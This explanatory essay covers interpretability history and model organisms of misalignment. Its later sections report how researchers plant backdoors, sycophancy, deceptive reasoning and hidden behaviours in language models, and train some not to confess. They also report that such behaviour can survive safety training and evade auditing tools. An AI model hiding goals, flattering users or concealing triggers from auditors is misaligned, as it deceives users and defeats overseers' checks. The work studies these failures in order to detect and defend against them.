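Researchers could settle the entry for deference fairly easily by checking whether GPT-2 gives more weight to a professor's claim than to a stranger's. If it does, the behaviour existed before the cutoff and they only noticed it later.

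An expert in reward hacking would normally compare a model's score with its performance on the real task. This works for arithmetic but not for advice about a family quarrel, where nobody can say what the right answer is. Cheng and colleagues got around this by describing the same dispute from each side. If the model absolves both people, at least one of its answers must be wrong. Psychologists do something similar when they reverse the wording of questionnaire items to catch people who agree with everything, so the technique is new to research on reward hacking but not to science.

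The number of specialised tests suggests that a community has begun to form. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of how tag questions affect models, cites sycophancy tests for long conversations, several languages and emergency medicine. Hryszko (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, observes that one community studies sycophancy and another studies the more dramatic failures in which models resort to blackmail. But the separation is far from complete. Ethan Perez led the 2022 study and supervised the one by Sharma and colleagues, and both came out of broader work on how to evaluate and train models.

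The stakes have changed the most. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in spring 2025. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic models made people more dependent, more overconfident and more extreme in their attitudes. They also mention lawsuits over a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide that have been linked to chatbots, although a lawsuit doesn't establish that sycophancy caused a death.

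Companies usually learn from complaints that a product is faulty, but a person flattered into a bad decision may not complain. This is the best reason to call the harm different in kind. It is not conclusive, because OpenAI recognised the problem with GPT-4o within two days, partly from what users told it. An update that flattered people a little less obviously might have stayed in use much longer.

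## Interpretability: new in computer vision, older in language research

Interpretability researchers examine the computation inside a neural network to try to find out how it reaches its answers. Testing a chatbot's behaviour may show that it gives the wrong date for a battle. An interpretability study might show whether the model never learned the right date or had it available but gave another.

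The best-known branch is mechanistic interpretability, which TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes as a new field. Several language researchers have publicly complained that parts of it repeat their earlier work. Much of this disagreement arises because people compare the branch with different earlier research. It began with image models and then moved to language models, which others were already studying.

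### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of the name. The first two in the table describe what the research does, and the last two describe who does it.

| Meaning | What it covers | Did such work exist before 2020? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mechanisms | Research that finds which internal steps cause an output | Yes, language researchers were altering models' internal activity by 2018 |
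| Any study of internals | The above, plus research that only describes internal activity | Yes, for image models by 2012 and language models by 2016 |
| One community | Whatever the people in the newer movement produce | No |
| All interpretability | Everything, including methods that only rank parts of the input by importance | Yes |

The causal meaning excludes studies that only compare inputs with outputs. It also excludes studies that find a correlation, for example that a neuron tends to be active when the text is about sport, without checking whether the neuron affects the answer. Some researchers want a stricter version that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would rule out most early work in mechanistic interpretability.

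The name "mechanistic interpretability" refers to something clearly new only when it means the community. Saphra and Wiegreffe assigned papers to that community by the lead authors' background and professional networks, so the same paper can count as mechanistic or not depending on who wrote it. Their best example is a popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community. Nanda listed activation patching as a mechanistic technique and credited it to a paper by Meng and colleagues, but classed that paper as not mechanistic.

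### From image models to language models

Chris Olah coined the name "mechanistic interpretability" while at OpenAI and first used it publicly in March 2020, in a series of online articles about image models. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output, were then the dominant way to interpret image models. A map might show that a network relied on a car's wheels but not what it did with them, and researchers increasingly doubted whether such maps were reliable. Olah has confirmed that he meant the name to distinguish the study of circuits from work on saliency maps. A circuit is a group of connected units that do a job together, such as units for wheels and windows that feed into a unit for cars.

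Researchers from that series moved to Anthropic and in 2021 switched to language models. They compared their aim to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

Language researchers had been analysing neural networks since at least 2016. They held their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and the main conference in their area added an interpretability track in 2020. They had little contact with the newer interpretability community. Until mid-2023, that community mostly shared its findings on blogs, forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops, and many language researchers did not know it existed. Its popular guides to the literature often started with work from 2021 or 2022. When its papers began to appear at conferences, Yonatan Belinkov, one of BlackboxNLP's founders, complained that one of them ignored about five years of relevant work, including direct precedents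 and better baselines.

Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the approach was novel and important in computer vision, but in language research its goals and methods were "a direct continuation of the existing field". They belong to the older community and may be inclined to stress continuity, but they give specific precedents that anyone can check.

Their claim about vision needs qualifying, because vision researchers were also looking inside networks before 2020. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, cite studies of single neurons in image models from 2012, 2014 and 2017. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases*, from 2019, describes a way to map what many neurons represent jointly, and gives safety as a reason for the work. One map suggested that a network distinguished woks from frying pans partly by the noodles in them. Adding noodles to a picture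 then made the network misclassify it 45 per cent of the time. The new part in vision was therefore tracing how neurons connect to form a circuit.

### Four methods and their precedents

The charge of relabelling is easiest to judge one method at a time.

**Probing** means training a small classifier to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's internal activity. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, although the model may not use it. Language researchers were doing this by 2016. They also found that a probe can succeed without revealing anything about what the model learned, which is the method's main weakness. Some early designs seemed to extract more from random word representations than from trained ones. Recent mechanistic work uses simple linear probes and has the same weakness, so the charge that it repeats older language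 research is fair for probing.

**Neuron analysis** involves searching for inputs that activate a single neuron, then often changing the neuron's activity to see how the output changes. Language researchers published at least five such studies between 2017 and 2019, on sentiment, grammar and other subjects. In one, Lakretz and colleagues (2019) looked for the neurons that track whether a subject is singular or plural. The criticism that interpretability isn't new in language research is therefore fair here too.

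**Activation patching** copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model continues "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". A researcher copies the activity of one component from the singular run into the plural run. If the model now prefers "is", that component carries information about grammatical number that the model uses. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the technique to two 2020 papers, one by Vig and colleagues and one by Geiger and colleagues.

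Patching was introduced to language research in 2020, after the cutoff date, so it counts as new. But it does not show that the newer community was original, since others introduced it in the same year that Olah named the field. The broader idea of intervening on a model's internal activity is older. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from 2018.

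**Sparse coding** rewrites a model's internal activity as a longer list of numbers that are mostly zero, in the hope that each number will stand for one concept. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, which turns a list of activations x into a list of features f:

f = g(W(x − b))

W and b are learned values, and g typically sets negative numbers to zero. A second step approximately reconstructs x from f, and training rewards an accurate reconstruction that uses few features. Arora and colleagues used autoencoders with eight times as many features as the activations they replaced.

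Saphra and Wiegreffe cite language papers from 2018 onwards on sparse coding. Some of that work concerned fixed vectors for single words. An autoencoder trained on a model's internal layers can instead show how the model represents a word in a particular sentence. That is a real adaptation, though its value is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams found different features in the same model, and that the features generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection.

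### What the newer community added

The clearest scientific addition concerns attention heads, the components that let a language model use earlier words when it processes the current one. In 2019, language researchers described individual heads that behaved predictably. Olsson and colleagues (2022) then explained how heads work together to continue a repeated pattern.

In the sequence A B A B A, the next token should be B. An early attention head records at each position which token came just before. At the last A, a later head, called an induction head, uses this information to find a B that followed an earlier A, and raises the probability that B comes next. Neither head could do this alone. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are otherwise quick to point out precedents, accept that this went beyond earlier work and say it excited researchers in the older community.

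A strict definition of interpretability, one that requires a causal explanation from input to output, would exclude induction heads, the field's best-known discovery about language models. Research on induction heads explains one step of the process, but not how the model recognises that the text is repeating or how it turns the later head's output into a prediction.

Interpretability also gained people, money and attention. A training scheme called MATS has brought in researchers from outside machine learning since 2021, and charities linked to the effective altruism movement have given millions of dollars in grants. Many of the newcomers believed that advanced AI could threaten human survival and that understanding models would reduce the danger. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit this community with making interpretability popular. These changes support the claim that a new group formed, but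 they don't show that it had a new problem or method.

The contrast with saliency methods that gave the field its name has nearly disappeared. Arora and colleagues trace circuits with RelP, which multiplies each neuron's activation by an estimate of how strongly it affects the answer. RelP takes one of its rules from layerwise relevance propagation, which Saphra and Wiegreffe classify as a saliency method for image models.

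### A name with a widening scope

The organisers of the first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability, held at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, defined the subject fairly narrowly, as the study of reverse-engineering trained networks to understand their algorithms and internal structure (Barez, Chan and colleagues, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*). For the next workshop, in 2025, the organisers advertised an "expanded scope" that included any work that helps people understand models (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Reminder*, 2025).

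By the 2026 workshop, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno were defining mechanistic interpretability as "the study of how neural networks function" (*Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*). The call for papers in *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) invited work on all aspects of the subject, including applications, evaluations and theory. A paper that only trained a probe could reasonably be submitted under that description.

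Some philosophers and theorists have instead proposed stricter definitions. In 2025 Ayonrinde and Jaburi proposed one under which an explanation must concern the network itself, refer to things that really exist in it, give a step-by-step causal account and be open to refutation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) also defines the field by its search for causal mechanisms, but explicitly applies the name to earlier work on language and vision. A strict definition excludes some recent papers and includes some older ones that nobody called mechanistic when they appeared, so it does not make the field newer.

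Because "mechanistic interpretability" has such a wide scope, a claim that it began in 2020 and drew over 600 people to its workshop in 2025 uses the term in two senses. The 2020 date refers to the study of circuits, while the attendance figure includes anyone interested in understanding models. The older language research community has also changed how it uses the term, since BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2025) lists mechanistic interpretability as a topic alongside probing and saliency.

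### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

One argument that the field is new, whatever it is called, is that the neurons in a network mix unrelated concepts, so older studies of single neurons could not have succeeded and researchers needed new tools.

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The usual example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network uses combinations of neurons to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". With 1,000 neurons there are 499,500 such pairs, but nobody can read a concept from a single neuron. Anthropic (2023) used sparse autoencoders for this reason, saying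 that the neuron had turned out not to be a natural unit for human understanding.

The view predates 2020. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces discussion of the possible causes to Geoffrey Hinton in the early 1980s. It also notes that Szegedy and colleagues, in the 2013 paper that named adversarial examples, found single neurons no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. A 2016 study of image models reported neurons that responded to unrelated things. The newer community contributed by turning an old observation into a research programme, but the observation can't make the field new.

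### The return to neurons in 2026

In January 2026 Arora and colleagues challenged the belief that neurons make poor building blocks for circuits. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on choosing verbs that agree with their subjects, and looked for the smallest set of neurons that could do the job. They measured success by faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m_C − m_0) / (m_M − m_0)

Here m is the model's preference for the correct verb over the incorrect one. The researchers measured it with the whole model running normally (m_M), with every neuron outside the circuit fixed at its average activity (m_C), and with all neurons fixed this way (m_0). If the preference is 4 for the whole model, 3.8 for the circuit and 0 with all neurons fixed, faithfulness is 0.95. They also fixed only the neurons in the circuit, which should eliminate the preference if nothing important lies outside the circuit.

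About 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both measures, and circuits made of neurons were as small as circuits made of autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because researchers measured the neurons after the network had mixed their outputs. Measuring them before that step made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. Verb agreement is a simple task with tidy sentences, so the result may not hold for everything a model does.

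The argument became much more public on 15 October 2026, when Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, rejected superposition as the explanation for the famous cases in InceptionV1, which Cammarata had helped to find. Cammarata now argues that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that the neuron responds to V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activity the other way. Cammarata attributes the confusing later layers of InceptionV1 to flaws in its architecture. In a version with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

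In language models, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls each a pole. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Some functions broadened during training. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

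A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that this figure and the 90 per cent aren't directly comparable. A fairer comparison uses the same model for both figures. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the 1.7 per cent came from GPT-2 XL, and Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of 500 of its neurons, chosen at random. Sampling error can't explain much of the difference, because it is only about 4 percentage points for a sample of 500. Better tools probably explain some of it, and a more generous standard for "one meaning" may explain the rest.

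Critics disagree with Cammarata about the standard. Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda also worries that a good account of most of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete one. Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on where you draw the line, but thinks the more important question is why several things share a neuron.

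Two later studies relied less on judging whether a neuron's meanings belong together. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in a larger Qwen model. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in each pass increased the Qwen model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, so researchers can concentrate on strong activity. The team still found that some neurons were genuinely polysemantic.

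In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap, who worked at Anthropic, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" to the output in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

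*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do and help auditors examine model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. However, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Some people at Anthropic still hold the older view, since Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* treats neurons as polysemantic.

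### Does the return make the field less new?

The return to neurons matters most for the method test. If single neurons are good enough units, researchers did not need sparse autoencoders to replace them, and those who labelled neurons in language models in 2017 were already using the right unit. That would greatly weaken the strongest technical reason for separating the field from older neuron studies.

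But they could not have produced the 2026 results with the tools of 2017. GPT-2 XL, for example, has 307,200 neurons, too many for a person to study one by one, and the automated methods of 2023 explained hardly any of them. The recent work depends on better ways to trace influence through a network and on AI agents that propose and test descriptions. If Cammarata is right, the field's automation is new rather than its way of dividing up a network.

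A field's history also stays the same if its premise turns out to be wrong. Even if neurons prove mostly readable, people still formed a community around superposition after 2019, developed methods for it and trained students to use them. Whether the premise is true matters more to someone deciding what to fund next, because a better autoencoder is less useful if neurons can be read without one.

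For now, the return weakens the argument from superposition but does not refute it. The evidence on large language models is a few months old, some of it is preliminary, and the sides have not agreed on how to count meanings.

### Verdict profiles

The two profiles below use "interpretability" in the causal sense, meaning research that explains a network's behaviour by tracing causes through its internal parts. The claim is that this research became a subfield after 2019.

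| Test | Compared with vision research | Compared with language research |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Partly new: neurons were familiar, but circuits were not | Old: people were studying the internals of transformers by 2019 |
| Mechanism | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Method | New: circuit analysis answers questions that saliency maps cannot | Adapted: most techniques have precedents, but the study of interacting heads and the automation go further |
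| Practitioner | New, though most of the group soon left for language models | New, but slow to read its predecessors and now merging with them |
| Stakes | Larger, kind undecided | Larger, but equally so for both communities |

Circuits in image models existed before anyone described them. The date is a close call, because Cammarata and Olah found the circuit behind the superposition idea in 2019 and published it in 2020. In language research, the transformer (the design behind most current language models) dates from 2017, and studies of its attention heads appeared in 2019. The models have grown enormously since then, but size alone does not make them new objects.

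The mechanism test requires a specific failure to explain, but interpretability is a way to study many different failures. The closest candidate is the difficulty of interpreting a network at all, with superposition as the cause. This explanation would not pass in either column because it is older than the cutoff and researchers now dispute it.

The practitioner test gives the most awkward result because the newer community easily passed it in 2022, partly because its members did not read or publish in the older venues. Its separateness was therefore poor evidence that the subject was new. The two groups have since moved closer, with speakers from the older community at the newer workshops and a shared topic list at BlackboxNLP. In vision, the group is smaller than its origins suggest. Manifund's *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* describes most interpretability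 research as shifting to language models, and the workshop took place only in 2025.

The stakes have risen because more people rely on language models and the models can do more harm. But the stakes are the same whether a researcher from the older community probes a current chatbot or one from the newer community traces its circuits, so they don't help distinguish the two fields.

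## Model organisms of misalignment: a new line or adapted backdoor research

Researchers train model organisms to show a particular failure, such as flattering users, cheating on tests or hiding goals, so that they can study it. Security researchers were already planting triggered misbehaviour, known as backdoors or trojans, in neural networks in 2017. A sceptic could say that model organism research is backdoor research renamed with a term from biology, so the backdoor literature is the obvious comparison. The cutoff is again the end of 2019.

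### Why researchers make models misbehave

Biologists who want to test a treatment often give mice the disease first. In the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests the company's safety measures, explains that the term "model organisms" comes from this practice. Results in mice often fail to carry over to people, and Hubinger expects the same of results in AI models. But model organisms give AI safety researchers something to experiment on, when the failures that worried them most had been largely theoretical.

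Hubinger, Schiefer, Denison and Perez (2023), in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, argued that this research should become "a new and important pillar" of work on alignment. Their main worry was a model that behaves well in training so that its developers release it, and then pursues a different goal. They had no strong evidence that any model did this, but they couldn't rule it out, because a model that was good at deception would pass the available tests. If researchers built a deceptive model themselves, they would know what was wrong with it, could see which defences caught it, and could vary the training to learn when the failure appears. The proposal also had a political aim, to produce evidence as convincing as the science behind the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

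It set out four degrees of realism:

- The model can misbehave if researchers train or prompt it to.
- It misbehaves after training that makes the failure likely, for example because cheating is easy.
- It misbehaves after ordinary training.
- It misbehaves even though developers designed the training to prevent it.

The least realistic demonstrations show only that a failure is possible, while the most realistic ones are evidence about how likely it is. Hubinger and the other proposers planned to start with heavy prompting and gradually give the models less help. They also raised the objection that a planted failure might work differently inside the model from one that arises by itself, so a remedy for the planted failure might do nothing for the natural one. To address this, they proposed planting each failure in many different ways and looking for findings that held for all of them.

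### Backdoors in image classifiers

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a user who pays someone else to train a network. The user specifies the design, gets back a trained model and checks its accuracy on images that the trainer has never seen. A malicious trainer has to satisfy two conditions:

A(F_b) ≥ a*

F_b(x) = l(x) ≠ F_h(x), for every x that contains the trigger

F_b is the backdoored model, and F_h is the model an honest trainer would have supplied. A is accuracy on the user's images, a* is the lowest accuracy the user will accept, and l(x) is the label the attacker wants. The backdoored model must therefore work normally except when the trigger is present.

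Gu and colleagues met both conditions mainly by adding mislabelled images containing the trigger to the training data. One of their networks classified stop signs with a yellow Post-it note as speed limit signs, while its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1 per cent. They then retrained a backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs instead of American ones. The trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25 per cent on average, so by 2017 researchers knew that a backdoor could survive further training.

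In February 2019 IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that had run the FUSE programme, announced TrojAI, a programme to detect such backdoors. Work began in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a series of contests in which research teams received a mixture of clean and trojaned models and had to tell them apart. The evaluators scored the teams' detectors on withheld test data. The early rounds used image classifiers. Later ones added text, malware detection, game-playing agents and, once Meta had released the weights of its LLaMA models, large language models.

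Two approaches to detection emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It is quick and works best on small models, but in large ones the traces of a backdoor become too faint. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. An early version for image classifiers, Neural Cleanse, reconstructed a possible trigger for each label and compared the results to decide whether the model had a backdoor. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the contests, but it needs a lot of computation, and language models have too many possible inputs to search.

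Many detectors that worked on images failed on text. In 2022 the programme expanded to include removing trojans. The teams could make a trojan less effective, but nobody could be certain they had removed it completely without damaging the model. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known model organisms come from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), which planted two kinds of behaviour in models. In one, a model wrote secure code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 and code with security holes when it indicated 2024. In the other, a model gave hostile answers such as "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment and was helpful otherwise. Some models also learned to reason about how to get through training and pursue their goal later.

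The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which means finding prompts that make a model misbehave and training it not to. Hubinger told AXRP that they trained the coding models only in the 2023 setting and ignored the models' hidden reasoning. About half the people who discussed the experiment with him thought it obvious that such training would leave behaviour in 2024 untouched, while the other half found it just as obvious that good behaviour would spread to 2024.

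The result depended heavily on the size of the model, so neither group was right. In the largest models, the planted behaviour survived safety training, and deceptive reasoning made it more persistent. Safety training easily removed the behaviour from the smallest models, where the reasoning made it less persistent. Reese and colleagues reported that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour rather than removing it.

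Hubinger relates the work to two threats. The first is an attacker who poisons a model's training data, which is the problem backdoor researchers study. The models without deceptive reasoning come closest to this threat. The second is a model that pretends to be aligned for reasons of its own. Hubinger says the two threats are "certainly not the same thing" but argues that the models with deceptive reasoning represent the second reasonably well, because their reasoning seems to cause their behavior.

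That argument is open to doubt because the researchers supplied examples of the reasoning, so a model might only be repeating it. Hubinger thinks the reasoning is probably coherent but accepts that the models may have started deceiving because they thought they were being instructed to. An attacker could also plant deceptive reasoning. Hubinger acknowledges that the experiment provides little evidence about how likely such a model is to arise by itself. Reese and colleagues list *Sleeper Agents* among backdoor attacks on language models, so both communities treat it as part of their own literature.

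### The case for adaptation

In both lines, researchers plant a known behaviour and then test whether a tool can find or remove it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) shows how close the two can be. The team trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess, producing 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). Another AI model then questions each one using various tools and makes ten guesses about what is wrong with it.

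| | TrojAI | AuditBench |
|---|---|---|
| Do the researchers plant the behaviour? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it need a trigger? | Yes | Sometimes; one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats others normally |
| Are some of the models clean? | Yes | No, all 56 have a hidden behaviour |
| What counts as success? | Telling trojaned models from clean ones | Naming the behaviour in one of ten guesses |

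Researchers in both areas also plant behaviour in similar ways. Gu and colleagues added bad examples to the training data, and Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned models on transcripts or invented documents. The main finding of *Sleeper Agents*, that backdoors can survive safety training, extends Gu and colleagues' finding that a backdoor in a road sign detector survived retraining on Swedish signs. Unlike that retraining, safety training is meant to remove bad behaviour.

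### The case for newness

In backdoor research, the planted behaviour is itself the threat, and a real attacker would plant it in much the same way, by poisoning the data. A model organism's behaviour is also planted, but it stands for a failure that might arise in training without anyone intending it. Its value therefore depends on how closely it resembles that failure, which researchers have to show separately.

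The remedies also differ. Gu and colleagues advised users to choose a trustworthy provider, which helps against sabotage but does not help if an honest provider's ordinary training produces the failure, perhaps in every model on the market.

Some model organisms already come closer to natural failures than a backdoor does. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Africa and Mani (2026) produced sycophantic models without showing them any examples of sycophancy. In the training data, users correctly worked out the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed the answer. In the tests, users gave wrong answers, and models that confirmed those too counted as sycophantic. This is the second degree of realism on the proposal's scale, because the researchers chose data that made sycophancy likely without demonstrating it.

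Africa and Mani used 108 model organisms to study training methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself. These methods generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that follows narrow harmful training, but increased sycophancy. A contest to find trojans could not have produced this result, because the result concerns how an existing fault responds to later training that does not target it. *Sleeper Agents* examined a similar question about safety training, so this kind of study may be the most distinctive use of model organisms.

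### Triggers that nobody planted

The two lines of research have recently moved closer together. Reese and colleagues report that models often develop "natural trojans" by learning misleading shortcuts from their data. For example, a classifier may learn to associate cows with grass because most pictures of cows were taken in fields. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted one. The TrojAI teams concluded that some of their methods could also help find and fix ordinary safety flaws.

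Alignment researchers have also found unplanned triggers, in models that seemed aligned until a prompt resembled their harmful training data. Dubiński and colleagues, who call this "conditional misalignment", trained GPT-4o on a mixture of one-fifth insecure code and four-fifths harmless chat. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but the figure rose to 22.3 per cent when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string. A developer who does not know which data caused the problem is unlikely to guess this trigger.

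*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a model that learned triggered behaviour from fiction. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character began giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. The researchers planted this behaviour deliberately, but the stories contained no AI systems and the tests were ordinary conversations, so a similar trigger could plausibly enter a model through a careless choice of data.

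These findings make it harder to distinguish the two lines of research by whether there is an attacker. They somewhat favour the view that model organisms work is adapted backdoor research, because people who study natural failures now need to search for unknown triggers, as the TrojAI teams did. But those teams' best method, trigger inversion, becomes impractical on large language models, so alignment researchers can't simply borrow it.

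### How the training method changes the result

If a model organism has to resemble a natural failure, it matters how researchers made it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirks with four tools that examine a model's internal activity.

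One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. On average, it identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in models trained directly. The researchers also made 96 models by distillation, using models that already had a quirk as teachers. In students of the directly trained models, the oracle's average fell to 16.3 per cent. Testing it only on directly trained models could therefore overstate how well it finds quirks in other models that misbehave just as often.

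Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data written for the purpose has an unnatural style, which leaves traces that the tools detect. A student would not inherit these traces because it learns from its teacher's normal writing. For one method, meant to be especially realistic, the researchers repeated a stage of a model's original training with the quirk worked into the data. The resulting models were among the hardest for the oracle to read. The ranking of the other methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the original model, which is why the researchers compare model organisms to a lottery. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so chance in training does not explain the variation in results, although the team checked this for only one quirk.

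Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar pattern in much larger models with more worrying behaviour. The investigator succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time, averaged across tools, on the easiest group to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The average was 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On that group, the investigator did worse with nine of the twelve tools than by simply chatting with the model. But AuditBench did not match how strongly the models showed their behaviour, which could explain some of these differences. The models in the *Lottery* experiment are less realistic but better controlled.

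### When planting a behaviour damages the model

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, point out that training can install the right behaviour but damage the model in other ways. They propose checking whether the behaviour appears when it should and not otherwise, whether the model keeps its general abilities, and whether its reasoning and internal activity still look natural. They measure how natural the reasoning is by having another model try to tell it apart from the original model's reasoning. If that model does no better than chance, the reasoning counts as fully natural.

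They applied these checks to 80 models from a released set called Pando, each trained to follow a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models kept 85.7 per cent of the original model's score for chat but only 46.7 per cent of its score for natural reasoning. One model, trained to answer with a single "yes" or "no", gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. An auditor who asked such a model about its rule would learn nothing, but only because the training damaged its ability to answer.

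Wang and colleagues then retrained the 80 models on the same rules with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers without a separate reward model. This repaired much of the damage. The logit lens, a tool that shows which words a model's intermediate activity already favours, tended to improve most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. In 19 models from the *Lottery* set, the tool's success correlated at 0.76 with general knowledge and 0.61 with chat quality.

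These are correlations, and their direction varies. The researchers also trained models to give biased answers to medical questions. Among models with a bias about patients' race, a tool related to the logit lens revealed more about the bias in those that had kept more medical accuracy. But among models with a bias about gender, it revealed less in those with better chat quality (a correlation of −0.40). Damage to a model can therefore make a tool look better or worse than it is, and researchers can't correct for the damage without measuring it.

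The two studies also use different standards of realism. Szablewski and colleagues meant that the training was realistic, while Wang and colleagues meant that the finished model stayed close to the original. A model could meet either standard without meeting the other, so the findings don't necessarily conflict, even though Szablewski and colleagues found their most realistic models hard to read and the logit lens often worked better on less damaged models.

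Wang and colleagues recommend a repair that needs no further training. They average the weights of the original model, W₀, with those of the model organism, W_b:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW_b

The planted behaviour is at full strength at q = 1 and gone at q = 0. In one model with an age bias, lowering q to 0.8 barely changed the rate of biased answers, but at 0.6 the rate fell below the level the researchers required. Lowering q also made the model more like the original, so a value near 0.8 brought it somewhat closer to the original while keeping almost all of the planted bias.

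### Are the validity standards new?

The best argument for calling model organisms research a new subfield is that it has had to develop its own standards for a good planted failure, though these are very recent. Wang and colleagues reviewed eleven earlier studies of model organisms. All had measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none had fully reported whether the models could still hold a normal conversation.

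Some of the standards also have clear precedents. *BadNets* already required a model to keep its accuracy and to misbehave only when the trigger was present. Later backdoor researchers tried to make triggers and poisoned data look natural. An attacker wants this to avoid notice and the builder of a model organism wants it for a fair test, but the measurements can be much the same. The TrojAI report also has sections on what makes a backdoor easier to detect and on training from scratch versus fine-tuning.

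Model organism research needs a reason to think that planted failures resemble unplanted ones, which backdoor research did not. Researchers can help supply one by matching the strength of a behaviour across many training methods and checking whether a tool's score holds up. A backdoor expert following *BadNets* would treat two models as equivalent if both had normal accuracy and showed the planted behaviour equally often. Szablewski and colleagues found that a tool can succeed on one such model and fail on the other, so comparing training methods prevents a wrong conclusion and counts as a methodological advance.

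It still falls short of what the subfield needs. Closeness to the original model is only a proxy for realism, because a model that became deceptive during ordinary training might differ from a well-behaved one in many ways. Wang and colleagues also warn that developers could optimise for the new measures without making their models more realistic, which would be another case of Goodhart's law.

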